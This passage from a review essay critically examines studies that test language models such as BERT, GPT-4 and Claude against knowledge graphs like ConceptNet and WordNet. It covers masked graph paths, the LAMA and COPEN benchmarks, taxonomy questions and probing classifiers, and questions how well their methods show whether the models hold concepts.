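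The flat part of the curve includes only three models. With variation of 5 points either way, a real gain of 3 or 4 points between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters could easily go unnoticed. The paper does not give the number of runs or explain what changed between them. A fixed model gives the same probabilities for the same input, so the runs may have used different paths or hidden different words. The scores appear only as a plotted curve, so other researchers have little to check.

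### From failed paths to missing concepts

The researchers then examined the paths that the models had failed to complete, and report that almost all of these "false paths" involve strongly typed objects (things that belong to a definite real-world kind) and their properties. One of their four examples is the Volvo path. Another places retrograde motion (a planet's apparent backward movement) in the context of astronomy, then classes astronomy as physics. A third goes from "handicapped" to "unfit" by SimilarTo, then to "unhealthy" by RelatedTo. The last classes ultimate frisbee as a field game, and a field game as an outdoor game.

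Roy and colleagues see this as support for others' earlier observations, based on questions about physical tasks such as stacking blocks, that language models lack a conceptual model of the world. They conclude that language models are "stochastic control processes for plausible language pattern generation", meaning systems that produce likely-looking text by weighing probabilities. They add that the models don't give these patterns the meaning that a knowledge graph records, and that relying on language models alone for high-stakes decisions would be unsafe and irresponsible.

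The concentration of failures on typed objects would be informative if the models had done much better on other paths, but the paper gives no counts for either group. If 90% of all the paths concern typed objects and a model fails equally often on every kind of path, then 90% of its failures will concern typed objects too. The researchers needed the failure rate for each group, which a breakdown by relation would have partly supplied.

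A breakdown would also have shown how much of the test concerns concepts. The 35 relations include FormOf, which links "leaves" to "leaf", and EtymologicallyRelatedTo, which connects words with a shared history. Speer and colleagues describe ExternalURL as linking a term to a web address in another database. Failing to supply that address doesn't show that a model misunderstands what the term refers to.

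Three of the four published examples contain phrases joined by underscores, such as "slow_down" and "outdoor_game". BERT fills each mask with a single token, so it cannot put a whole phrase into one gap. The paper does not explain how the researchers scored such phrases, or which word they hid in each example. If they hid "slow_down" behind one mask, BERT would have failed regardless of what it had learned about cars.

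Some paths are also open to question. Many people would deny that having a disability makes someone unfit, let alone unhealthy, and an astronomer may not accept that astronomy is a kind of physics. A model that fills those gaps with different words is not obviously wrong.

Roy and colleagues report no human baseline, which would have settled several of these points. If a hundred people had up to five guesses to complete "volvo IsA car CapableOf", many of them might never say "slow down". Most adults have the concept of a car, so if people scored about as low as the models, the low scores could not show that the models lacked a concept.

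Successes on this test are also hard to interpret, since word association alone could produce many of them. An item can separate association from knowledge of the category only if association favours a wrong answer, as when the words that usually appear near "whale" suggest "fish" but the correct category is "mammal". HANS applied this principle to sentence pairs, but the masked paths were not chosen to meet it. A model could therefore score high or low whether or not it has the concept.

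The experiment supports the narrower claim that five fairly small models did not reliably reproduce the particular words in these graphs when prompted with raw paths. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023, since GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The curve stops at that size, so it can't show how larger models perform, and it provides very little evidence about the models of 2026.

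### GLUE with graph paths added

The second part of the paper proposes a change to GLUE. Roy and colleagues think that what GLUE's tasks test is meaningless unless it is tied to the kind of meaning recorded in a knowledge graph. They therefore attached graph paths to the items of five tasks: MNLI, RTE, QQP, QNLI (which pairs questions with statements) and WNLI (which depends on working out what a pronoun refers to).

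To find relevant paths, a program picks out every run of one to five tokens in each item, to catch long names as well as single words. The MNLI hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" has ten words. If each word counts as one token, it contains 40 such runs, including 10 single words and 9 pairs. Most of them, such as "too much to", are useless. "Cheese" and "dairy" are more promising, and the program might attach a link from "cheese" to "dairy product". The researchers limited paths to two hops because they found that longer ones brought in irrelevant concepts.

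They propose scoring each model on the augmented data with the usual accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for the GLUE question and with %Top@5 for the paths. They consider both kinds of score necessary to determine conclusively whether a model understands concepts. A model with high accuracy but a low path score would be suspected of using shortcuts.

This is the most useful idea in the paper, because it compares two sources of evidence about the same material. Its value depends on whether the attached paths are relevant to the question. In the cheese item, knowing that cheese is a dairy product helps, but the answer also depends on the phrase "too much to abstain", which a link between foods doesn't cover. A model could fill every gap correctly and get the label wrong, or the reverse, and neither result would explain the other.

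Roy and colleagues rely on the graphs because people curated them and, they argue, largely agree on what the links mean. In practice, the agreement is uneven. ConceptNet lists "dog" as an antonym of "car", and "a popular word" as one of the things a car is a type of. A model would score lower on paths through links like these if its answers didn't match them.

Comparing the two scores also requires measuring both on the same models, but the paper gives no GLUE accuracy alongside the path scores for either the BERT models or GPT-Neo. The augmented benchmark was built to test whether a model can score high on a benchmark while having a poor grasp of the graph, and the paper presents no example of this.

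### Later work by the same group and tests of larger models

No later study appears to have made the missing comparison. Nobody outside the group appears to have used the augmented GLUE data or reported %Top@5 on these paths for a newer model.

The group then tried to improve models with graph knowledge. In *RDR*, Zi, Veeramani and colleagues (2023) used the same five sources and 35 relations, with about 300,000 small subgraphs. They trained BERT and two related models to combine a paraphrase of the input, a numerical summary of the relevant part of the graph, and a classifier that gives the answer. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. BERT, for example, went from 82.4% to 83.3% on MNLI items from the same genres as the training data, and from 66.1% to 67.9% on RTE.

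Zi and colleagues knew that models can exploit accidental patterns in added knowledge just as they do in questions, so they used a random 10% of the graph's triples in each training run to discourage this. But they reported only GLUE accuracy, which doesn't establish whether the extra point came from better use of concepts or from new accidental patterns.

In the 2023 workshop paper *Knowledge-Infused Self Attention Transformers*, Roy, Zi and colleagues add information from ConceptNet and WordNet to several models at different depths. They combine average GLUE accuracy and accuracy at predicting graph links into a single score. For XLNet, a model from the same period as BERT, the score was 65 when they added the graph information only at the first stage and 81 when they added it throughout.

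However, the link predictions in that figure come from a separate component that encodes the graph, so the figure can't show whether the language model has learned the links. The figure also comes from scoring single links, which the masked-path paper had called too weak.

Other researchers have tested larger models, but on a different task. In *Navigating Semantic Relations*, Gawin, Sun and Kejriwal (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini pairs of ConceptNet nodes, 100 for each relation, and asked for the relation between the two nodes. In one version, the model saw examples of each relation under a neutral label such as "Relation 1", so it could not simply recall a triple from its training text. Its agreement with ConceptNet was 0.094 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.385 when the model chose from only five relations.

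The model often chose IsA when ConceptNet had a different relation. With the full list of relations, it chose IsA more often than the correct answer for 13 of them. Some of the difficulty must come from the list, since Synonym, SimilarTo and RelatedTo overlap so much that a careful person could mix them up. Gawin and colleagues conclude that the model falls well short of human common sense, but they did not test any people either.

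*Relational Learning in Pre-Trained Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on a task closer to rebuilding a graph. The researchers took small pieces of ConceptNet around ten everyday words, such as "dog", "cake" and "table". They gave each model the words in a piece and asked which were most closely related. The score was the number of missing or extra links divided by the number of links in the original, so a perfect copy would score 0.

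Averaged over the ten words, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both score 0.98 and Llama-2-70B scores 1.11. A model that drew no links would score 1. The researchers nevertheless conclude that language models organise things much as the real world does, and they rank GPT-4 first overall. The averages for the ten printed words support neither claim, but it is hard to believe that GPT-4 had learned almost nothing about how dogs, cakes and tables relate to other things. More probably, ConceptNet's few links around each word are one of many reasonable selections, and the model produced another.

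## Prompted tests of single facts, category chains and graph structure

Roy and colleagues gave their models paths in raw graph notation, but most researchers who prompt a model with facts from a graph first write each triple as an ordinary sentence. The standard example is LAMA (Language Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* They designed it to measure how many facts a model can recall, which it does well, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model understands concepts. Later researchers went further by designing tests of whole category chains and of larger patterns in a graph.

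### From triples to sentences

Petroni and colleagues wrote a template for each of 41 Wikidata relations, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They filled the first slot and masked the second, as in "Dante was born in ___", and the model gets the fact right if its first guess is "Florence". For 16 ConceptNet relations, they used sentences such as "Ravens can ___" from the collection of everyday statements on which ConceptNet was first built. Every answer is a single token.

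The larger version of BERT correctly answered 32.3% of the Wikidata items and 19.2% of the ConceptNet items. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0% and 4.8%. As with the masked paths, some reasonable answers counted as wrong, such as "wings" for "Birds have ___", where the answer key has "feathers".

Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have answered correctly by learning which words go together, without understanding the sentences that contain them.

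### What BERT used to fill the gaps

Many people in LAMA were born in the same few cities, so a model that always guesses a famous city will often be right. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second set of questions covering the same 41 relations, in which each possible answer occurs equally often. BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA's Wikidata facts to 16.5% on the new set.

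BERT's guesses barely changed on the new set. The five most common answers to each relation covered 8% of the items on average, but BERT's five most common guesses covered 52%. The researchers then masked the subject too, leaving "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". For more than half of the relations, BERT's guesses for the second gap correlated strongly with its guesses when the subject was given. A prompt that misstated the relation could even score higher than an accurate one if it fitted the answer key better. When the question was where a person had worked, BERT scored 11% with "used to work in" and 40% with "was born in".

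Accuracy may have fallen partly because BERT lacked some of the facts. An even spread of answers includes more obscure places, and Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT did better on answers that appeared often in its training text. But missing facts alone don't explain why BERT kept predicting the same few places.

The ConceptNet items come closer to testing concepts, but small changes to them make BERT produce many more errors. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that BERT completed both "A beagle is a type of ___" and "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog". It completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". When they put a misleading wrong answer in front of 146 ConceptNet items that BERT had answered correctly, its accuracy on those items dropped from 100% to 17%.

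The fill-in test is somewhat unfair to BERT because it requires an answer, and ordinary text rarely explains what a beagle is not. Kassner and Schütze also trained a version of BERT on an artificial set of true and false sentences, and it learned to sort new ones perfectly, so BERT's design doesn't prevent it from handling "not". But a model that gives "dog" for both beagle sentences can't have reached the first answer by working out what the sentence claims. The association between "beagle" and "dog" is enough to produce both answers.

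Someone who knows that a robin is a bird doesn't have to learn separately that robins are birds, but BERT did worse with plurals when asked for the categories of things. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) reports that in a test by Ravichander and colleagues, its accuracy dropped from 68% with singular words to 44% with plural ones. *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023) mentions memorised word pairs as a possible explanation.

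### COPEN and its three tasks

One response is to ask models directly about categories instead of facts. *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this with three tasks based on a taxonomy of 446 concepts built from DBpedia and Wikidata.

In the similarity task, the model must choose which of 21 candidates belongs to the same category as a named thing. For the football club Inter Milan, the right choice is another club, Pohang Steelers of South Korea. The city of Milan is a wrong choice, although its name appears near Inter Milan's far more often than Pohang Steelers does.

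In the property task, the model judges whether statements such as "Mammals raise their young on milk" are true or false. Peng and colleagues also arranged some statements in chains. With the chain horse → mammal → animal, the model has to accept the milk statement for horses and mammals and reject it for animals in general. It gets credit for the chain only if it judges every statement correctly.

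The third task tests whether a model can choose a category that fits the context. For the sentence "Dolly is running on the grassland" and the same chain, the right answer is "animal", because nothing in the sentence shows that Dolly is a horse or even a mammal.

Peng and colleagues tested small versions of six models, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 (a Google model that turns one text into another). The table shows their accuracy after fine-tuning on the task. The training and test questions came from different branches of the taxonomy, so fine-tuning could teach a model the form of the task but not the categories in the test.

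| Task | Guessing | Six fine-tuned models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the thing of the same category | 4.8% | 18.3–27.9% | 79.5% |
| Judge a single statement | 50.0% | 68.1–72.5% | 91.4% |
| Judge every statement in a chain | 7.2% | 16.7–23.2% | 91.2% |
| Choose the category that fits the context | 27.7% | 47.4–54.2% | 85.6% |

The similarity scores are very low by design. Peng and colleagues used an older set of word representations, which reflect how words occur together, to find and remove the items where the right answer was also the candidate most closely associated with the name. A program that always chose the most closely associated candidate by the same measure would therefore score about zero on the remaining items. They also removed items where the name and the answer shared a word, such as Stanford University and University of California. Without fine-tuning, BERT had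 scored 69% on items with a shared word, against 20% on the items they kept.

The filter makes the task a better test of whether a model can resist an association. But it also removed the items BERT found easiest, so the 20% isn't the share of things BERT can sort into categories. That score is still well above both guessing and pure association, so BERT had learned something about categories beyond what the older word representations captured.

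### Single statements and whole chains

The property task had no such filter. Fine-tuned models judged about 70% of its single statements correctly but only about 20% of its chains, while people scored about 91% on both. Peng and colleagues conclude that the models can recall the properties of individual concepts but hardly understand how properties pass down a hierarchy.

Much of the drop is arithmetic. A model that guesses gets each statement right half the time and each chain right 7.2% of the time, so an average chain behaves like one of about 3.8 statements, because $0.5^{3.8} \approx 0.072$. If a model judged each statement separately, with a 70% chance of being right each time, its chain score would be about

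$$0.70^{3.8} \approx 0.26$$

The real scores, 17% to 23%, are a little lower. People, surprisingly, got 91% of chains right. If they had judged each statement independently, with a 91.4% chance of being correct, they would have got only about 71% ($0.914^{3.8}$). Their errors evidently cluster, so that someone who understands a property gets the whole chain right. The models' errors show no sign of clustering, which is better evidence about whether they understand concepts than their drop from 70% to 20%.

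Even the scores of 17% to 23% may overstate what the models know. Before fine-tuning, BERT, GPT-Neo and T5 scored 49% to 56% on single statements, which is close to chance, yet all three got exactly 23 of the 102 chains right (22.5%). Each model probably gave the same answer to nearly every statement, which gets a chain right whenever that answer is correct for all its statements. If so, a program with no knowledge could match the best fine-tuned model on chains by always giving the same answer.

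The errors on single statements also look like word association. In most of them, the model accepted a false statement. For each false statement, Peng and colleagues found the Wikipedia text that matched its words most closely. The closer the match, the more often the fine-tuned models called the statement true. The researchers suggest, for example, that a passage about a monuments fund and a temple's painted decoration could lead a model to accept "Monuments are used for decoration".

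On the third task, the models often failed to use the context. Without fine-tuning, between 59% and 77% of their wrong answers were the same ones they gave when the researchers removed the sentence. The Dolly example also shows a weakness in the task, because "mammal" is true of a horse called Dolly, though more specific than the sentence justifies. People disagreed with the answer key on about one item in seven.

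Larger models did better on some of these tests. T5 with 11 billion parameters reached 44% on the similarity task and 79% on single statements after a lighter form of fine-tuning. The researchers lacked the access needed to test GPT-3 on the chains.

### Nine tests of graph structure

COPEN covers taxonomy, but a knowledge graph also contains other kinds of structure. For example, if Lisa Simpson is Bart's sibling, then Bart is Lisa's sibling, and the wife of a child's father is often the child's mother. Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues wrote nine tests of such patterns for *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, using Wikidata facts written as fill-in-the-blank sentences like LAMA's. They tried several wordings of each sentence and kept the model's best answer.

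| Test | What earns credit | BERT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Recalling a link such as "sibling" in both directions | 11.86% | 38.19% |
| Asymmetry | Recalling a one-way link and not its reverse | 7.00% | 21.80% |
| Inverse relations | Recalling a link and its opposite, such as mother and child | 18.06% | 15.34% |
| Hierarchy | Drawing a two-step category conclusion | 0.00% | 28.57% |
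| Composition | Getting a third fact that follows from two others | 20.00% | 20.45% |
| Paths | Recalling two different links in a row | 7.03% | 6.37% |
| Facts about one thing | Recalling many facts about a well-connected thing | 8.40% | 23.10% |
| Bias | Recalling sensitive facts, such as gender or religion, mostly about obscure people | 0.00% | 54.10% |
| Ambiguity | Recalling the same kind of fact about a famous thing and a lesser-known one that is easy to confuse with it | 9.38% | 6.02% |

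GPT-4 averages 23.8%, while the researchers note that GPT models had scored up to 64% on LAMA. The average is hard to interpret because it combines nine different quantities. The bias test, for instance, measures ordinary recall of single facts, and GPT-4 scored highest there. GPT-4 passes the asymmetry test whenever it gets a fact right and fails to produce the reversed one, which does not require knowledge of why the reversal is wrong.

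Three of the formulas show what the structural scores measure. Written as counts over all the examples in a test, they are

$$\text{symmetry} = \frac{\text{both directions right}}{\text{at least one direction right}}$$

$$\text{hierarchy} = \frac{\text{both single links and the two-step conclusion right}}{\text{both single links right}}$$

$$\text{paths} = \frac{\text{both facts right}}{\text{at least one fact right}}$$

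Suppose a model is tested on 100 paths. It recalls both facts in 6 of them, exactly one in 34, and neither in 60. The score excludes the 60 paths where it recalls neither, so it is 6 / (6 + 34), or 15%.

Now suppose that the model can also recall one fact in each of 20 paths where it previously recalled neither. It recalls 20 more facts than before and still recalls all the earlier ones, but its score falls to 6 / 60, or 10%. This may be why BERT scored higher than GPT-4 on paths even though, by the researchers' count, GPT-4 was far better at recalling at least one fact per example.

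Like the masked paths, this test includes no question that requires both steps. It uses sentences of the form "Dante was born in ___" and "Florence is located in ___", but not the two-hop question, "In which country was Dante born?" The score measures joint recall, so it can't show whether GPT-4 can follow a path.

The hierarchy test does include the conclusion, since it in effect checks whether a model that links poodles to dogs and dogs to mammals also links poodles to mammals. Making that link is much closer to having a concept, but the fill-in format makes it hard to detect. "A poodle is a subclass of ___" has two correct endings here, "dog" and "mammal", and a first guess can only be one of them. When the researchers accepted any of the first five guesses, GPT-3's score rose from 21% to 54% and RoBERTa's from 0% to 68%. They had no five-guess figure for GPT-4.

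Some of these percentages are probably based on few examples. GPT-4's 28.57% matches fractions such as two in seven or four in fourteen, and the paper doesn't give the number of examples on which a model recalled both single links.

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues say in their introduction that BERT outperformed GPT-4 on inverse relations, composition and ambiguity, but their table shows GPT-4 slightly ahead on composition, by 20.45% to 20.00%. BERT does lead on inverse relations, ambiguity and paths, but the test gave it advantages. For an answer such as "Barack Obama", BERT received one mask for each token, which revealed the answer's length, and it got partial credit for predicting some of the tokens. GPT-4 had a single gap to fill. Since BERT's leads are all less than four points, these advantages are reason enough to doubt that it had a better grasp of any of these patterns.

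### Taxonomy questions for newer models

Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of prompts that have several correct endings. *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (Sun, Xin and colleagues, 2024) used them to test 18 models on ten taxonomies, from eBay's product categories to Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages. A typical question asks whether Sinitic is a type of Sino-Tibetan language, and the model may answer "I don't know". In the hard version, half of the questions name a wrong parent category that is closely related to the right one.

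On the hard questions, GPT-4 scored 92.1% on eBay's categories, 91.7% on a standard classification of diseases, 65.3% on living things and 62.6% on languages. Accuracy generally fell as the questions moved from broad categories to narrow ones. For example, GPT-4 placed Sinitic correctly but gave a wrong answer about Hailu, a dialect of Hakka Chinese.

Some of the scores were low because the models declined to answer. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, scored only 24.4% on the language questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But it answered "I don't know" to 71.4% of them and was right on about 85% of the rest. GPT-4 declined 15.4% of the language questions and was right on about 74% of the rest.

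Shared words in names can explain one of the higher scores. In the taxonomy of living things, most models did little better than guessing at the middle levels, then suddenly improved at the last step, from species to genus. The species *Verbascum chaixii* belongs to the genus *Verbascum*, so a model can answer by comparing the names. Sun and colleagues identify this cue and suspect a similar one in a taxonomy of medical side effects, where broader and narrower terms also share words.

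The wrong answers about rare languages mostly show missing facts. Few educated people could classify Hailu, but that doesn't mean they lack the concept of a language. Shopping categories are a fairer test because most adults know them, and GPT-4 scored between 81% and 92% on the three shopping taxonomies. Sun and colleagues did not report human scores on the same questions.

Verbs have taxonomies too. In WordNet, failing at something entails having tried it. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk*, asked GPT-3.5 and seven small open models about such pairs, both directly and in reverse form (whether not trying entails not failing). The models did moderately well, but none mastered the task.

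### Inheritance across languages

In *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs*, Arora, Jain and colleagues (2024) tested property inheritance in six languages, using 35 categories and 2,396 well-known members. They listed properties that every member should inherit, asked about the category and about each member, and counted how often the two answers contradicted each other. To take a made-up example, if a model answers that rivers carry water, it should also answer that the Seine does.

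| Model | English | German | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1 | 3.36% | 9.12% | 17.16% | 36.50% |
| Claude 2 | 3.37% | 4.96% | 11.69% | 18.53% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.13% | 1.86% | 7.27% | 14.69% |
| XGLM-7.5B, an open model | 36.61% | 36.50% | 35.65% | 33.59% |

XGLM had the highest rate in any language, 37.27% in Portuguese. Claude 3 Sonnet almost never contradicted itself in English but did so in about one in seven cases in Hindi.

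The English figure is impressive, but Arora and colleagues describe asking only about properties that the members should inherit. If the right answer is always "yes", a model that answers "yes" every time will produce no contradictions. Some questions about properties that members don't inherit, such as whether every river flows through Paris because the Seine does, would have ruled this out.

The Hindi figure has several possible causes. Arora and colleagues think the models' knowledge is tied too closely to the language they learned it in. In a separate test with factual questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's answers in English and Hindi contradicted each other 43.5% of the time, compared with 20.6% for English and German. But the questions were machine-translated, so some of the Hindi ones may have been unclear. A person with weak Hindi might also give inconsistent answers about rivers while still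 having the concept of a river. The conflict rate can't show whether a model has weak Hindi or has concepts only as words in a particular language, because either would produce the same pattern.

### How far the gap had closed by 2024

There is no single figure for the improvement because the early and later models were given different tests. BERT needed fine-tuning to judge about 68% of COPEN's single statements correctly. Two years later, GPT-4 answered 92% of the hard eBay questions correctly without fine-tuning, and Claude 3 Sonnet applied familiar properties to familiar things in English with almost no contradictions. For common categories in English, the failures that Kassner and Schütze found in BERT are a poor guide even to the models of 2024. The newest models in these studies were released in spring 2024 and are far weaker than today's, so their remaining errors on rare languages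 and in Hindi may also be out of date.

The chain result is harder to update because neither Sun and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues tested whether a model knows where in a chain a property stops applying. Sun and colleagues scored each link separately, and Arora and colleagues looked only at properties that should pass down. COPEN's chains required a model to accept that mammals raise their young on milk and deny that animals in general do. The 102 chains would be easy to give to a current model, and the human score of 91% provides a baseline that most of the other tests lack.

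## Looking for the graph inside the model

A prompted test scores only what a model outputs, so it can miss knowledge the model has if the prompt is awkward or the question has two correct endings. Some researchers instead examine the numbers a model computes as it processes each word. If they can work out from those numbers that a poodle is a dog and that a dog is a mammal, the model may hold something like the graph, even when it answers a fill-in-the-blank question wrong.

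### How a probing classifier works

A transformer gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector using information from other tokens in the text, so the vector for "lead" in a sentence about plumbing ends up different from the one in a sentence about walking a dog. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token.

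A probing classifier, or probe, is a small, separate program trained to detect particular information in these vectors. To look for category links, researchers freeze the language model's parameters, run sentences containing "poodle" and "dog" through it, and record the vectors for the two words. They train the probe on many such pairs, each labelled by whether the first thing is a kind of the second, and then test it on new pairs. The simplest probes are linear and only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the vectors. Others are small neural networks, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

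If the probe does well on new pairs, the vectors contain information from which it can work out category links.

### A taxonomy decoded from nine models

In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) used a small neural network to compare nine models with WordNet. Two of the nine, Word2Vec and GloVe, are older and much simpler than the rest. They give each word a single vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it, and use that vector in every sentence.

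For each item, the researchers chose a concept, a category above it and an unrelated concept, such as "poodle", "animal" and "hammer". These form six ordered pairs, and only (poodle, animal) is a true category link. The probe has to reject (animal, poodle), so detecting that two words are related is not enough.

No concept appeared in both the training and test sets. The researchers also tried to use each concept equally often as a category and as a member of one. Otherwise, the probe could have learned that "animal" is usually a category and answered "yes" regardless of the other word. When they replaced the models' vectors with random ones, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

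The table gives results for the largest version of each model. The last column comes from a second test, in which the researchers rebuilt part of WordNet.

| Model | F1 on pairs | Edits needed to correct the rebuilt tree |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.768 | 59 |
| GloVe | 0.788 | 58 |
| GPT-2 | 0.795 | 55 |
| T5 | 0.815 | 56 |
| BERT | 0.818 | 49 |
| XLNet | 0.821 | 50 |
| RoBERTa | 0.822 | 55 |
| ALBERT | 0.823 | 51 |
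| ELMo | 0.831 | 53 |

The smaller RoBERTa had the highest F1, at 0.839. If half of the test pairs are true links, as the paper suggests, a probe that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.67. Word2Vec's F1 is more than halfway from that baseline to RoBERTa's, even though Word2Vec learns only from which words occur near each other.

This makes the result hard to use as proof that a model has gone beyond surface patterns. Ordinary word statistics evidently contain much of the taxonomy, which is one reason other researchers have trained models on invented words, whose statistics they can control. The later models add only modestly to what word statistics provide.

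For the second test, the researchers chose 46 concepts that were not in the probe's training data. The probe scored every ordered pair, and an algorithm used the scores to build a single tree with each concept placed under its nearest category. The tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn this tree into WordNet's. BERT had the best result, but its tree still needed 49 changes, which is a lot for 46 concepts. If correcting a misplaced concept takes one deletion and one insertion, about half of the concepts were in the wrong place. The researchers found that BERT's tree had the main categories right but not the finer distinctions.

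The tree can be this poor even with an F1 above 0.8 on pairs, because 46 concepts make 2,070 ordered pairs and very few are true links. Even a low false positive rate then produces many wrong branches.

Scores dropped as concepts became more specific, and they also dropped for very common words, especially with Word2Vec, GloVe and GPT-2. All nine models had trouble with what WordNet calls taxonomic groups, such as biological families and genera. GPT-2's F1 on these groups was 0.30 and BERT's was 0.48, compared with BERT's 0.85 on social groups. Aspillaga and colleagues read some of the sentences and suspect that the context misled the models, because the sentences often still made sense with another concept in place of the group's name. Word2Vec, which ignores context, scored 0.69 on the same groups, which fits their explanation.

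### Six relations, their direction and their chains

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (July 2026), Cao, Yamada and colleagues extended the method from category links to six relations between nouns. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, which predicts the next word; ModernBERT, which fills gaps as BERT does; and LLaDA 8B, which fills in masked words over several rounds. They compared these models with fastText, which, like Word2Vec, gives each word a fixed vector.

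Their probe gives each relation $r$ a score for a pair of words $w$ and $v$:

$$\text{score}_r(w,v) = \mathbf{e}_w^{\top} W_r\, \mathbf{e}_v$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_w$ and $\mathbf{e}_v$ are the model's vectors for the two words, and $W_r$ is a grid of weights the probe learns for each relation. Combining $W_r$ with the vector for "robin" gives a direction, and the score is high if the vector for "bird" points that way. The probe predicts the relation with the highest score. It succeeds if the vectors for the categories a robin belongs to lie in one region of the space, those for its parts in another, and so on.

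The researchers trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its F1 score from the real probe's. The scores below are the differences, so zero means the real probe did no better than the one trained on random vectors. They are not comparable with the F1 scores of Aspillaga and colleagues, whose probe chose between only two answers.

| Relation of the second word to the first | Example | LLaMA | ModernBERT | LLaDA | fastText |
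|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | robin, bird | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Member of the category | bird, robin | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Whole | leg, body | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Part | body, leg | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Synonym | coach, bus | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Opposite | day, night | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| None | robin, hammer | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

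The probe was best at detecting that two words were unrelated. It was much less successful at identifying the relation between words that had one.

Two further tests concern properties that matter for having a concept. One checks whether the probe can identify the direction of a relation. A poodle is a kind of dog, not the reverse, so the probe should output "category" for (poodle, dog) and "member" for (dog, poodle). With LLaMA's vectors, it got both orders right for about a quarter of the category pairs, a score of 0.18 after the subtraction. No model scored higher on any relation.

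The other test is whether the links form chains. Aspillaga and colleagues had trained their probe on both direct and indirect links, so it could learn from examples that a poodle is an animal. Cao and colleagues trained theirs only on direct links, then tested it on concepts two to nine links apart. LLaMA's average F1 for the category relation was 0.55, compared with about 0.40 for random vectors. This gap shrank as the distance grew, and at nine links LLaMA scored lower than random vectors.

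The researchers also removed either the word or the information from its context. LLaMA's score on the category relation fell by 0.17 without the word and by 0.06 without the context information. Context mattered more for ModernBERT, whose score fell by 0.11 without the word and by 0.15 without the context information. Part of what a probe detects may therefore be that "robin" and "bird" appear in similar kinds of sentence, which could be a surface pattern.

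Cao and colleagues present their results as possible evidence against an old idea in linguistics, that the words around a word are enough to teach its meaning. The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion. Their probe can find only regions with straight boundaries, and Aspillaga and colleagues had failed to recover WordNet with linear probes but succeeded with a neural network. So the low scores could mean that the models lack the relations or that they store them in a form this probe can't detect. The largest models tested have 8 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

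### Information that a model holds but does not use

Even if a probe reads category links perfectly, the model might not use them when it answers a question. Similarly, a doctor's handwriting may reveal where they went to school without affecting the diagnosis. Aspillaga and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both acknowledge this limitation.

A probe's high score may also reflect what the probe learned in its own training rather than information in the model. In an earlier test of BERT by Ravichander and colleagues, which Cao and colleagues describe, a probe for category links scored above 90% when only the category word was new to it, but below 60%, close to guessing, when both words were new. Most of its apparent success had come from learning about particular words during its own training.

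Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and the vectors of ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. The vectors can't contain labels that the researchers have just made up, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

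$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

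Aspillaga and colleagues also used a neural network as their probe, but they kept all the test concepts out of its training, so memorising words could not help it. The vector for "poodle" might still record only that the word appears near "fur", "bark" and "leash", and the probe might itself learn how to turn such facts into category links. The random-vector check doesn't rule this out, because random vectors contain no such facts.

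*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as unlike natural language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but must keep one label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe was the least selective when measured with a control task, while its other tests suggested the opposite. Researchers still use control tasks, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to check that a probe detects more than a state's position in a chain of reasoning.

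Even a highly selective probe can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. To show that, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether its answer changes accordingly. The best-known experiments of this kind concern facts about people and places, not categories.

### The unstated middle of a two-hop question

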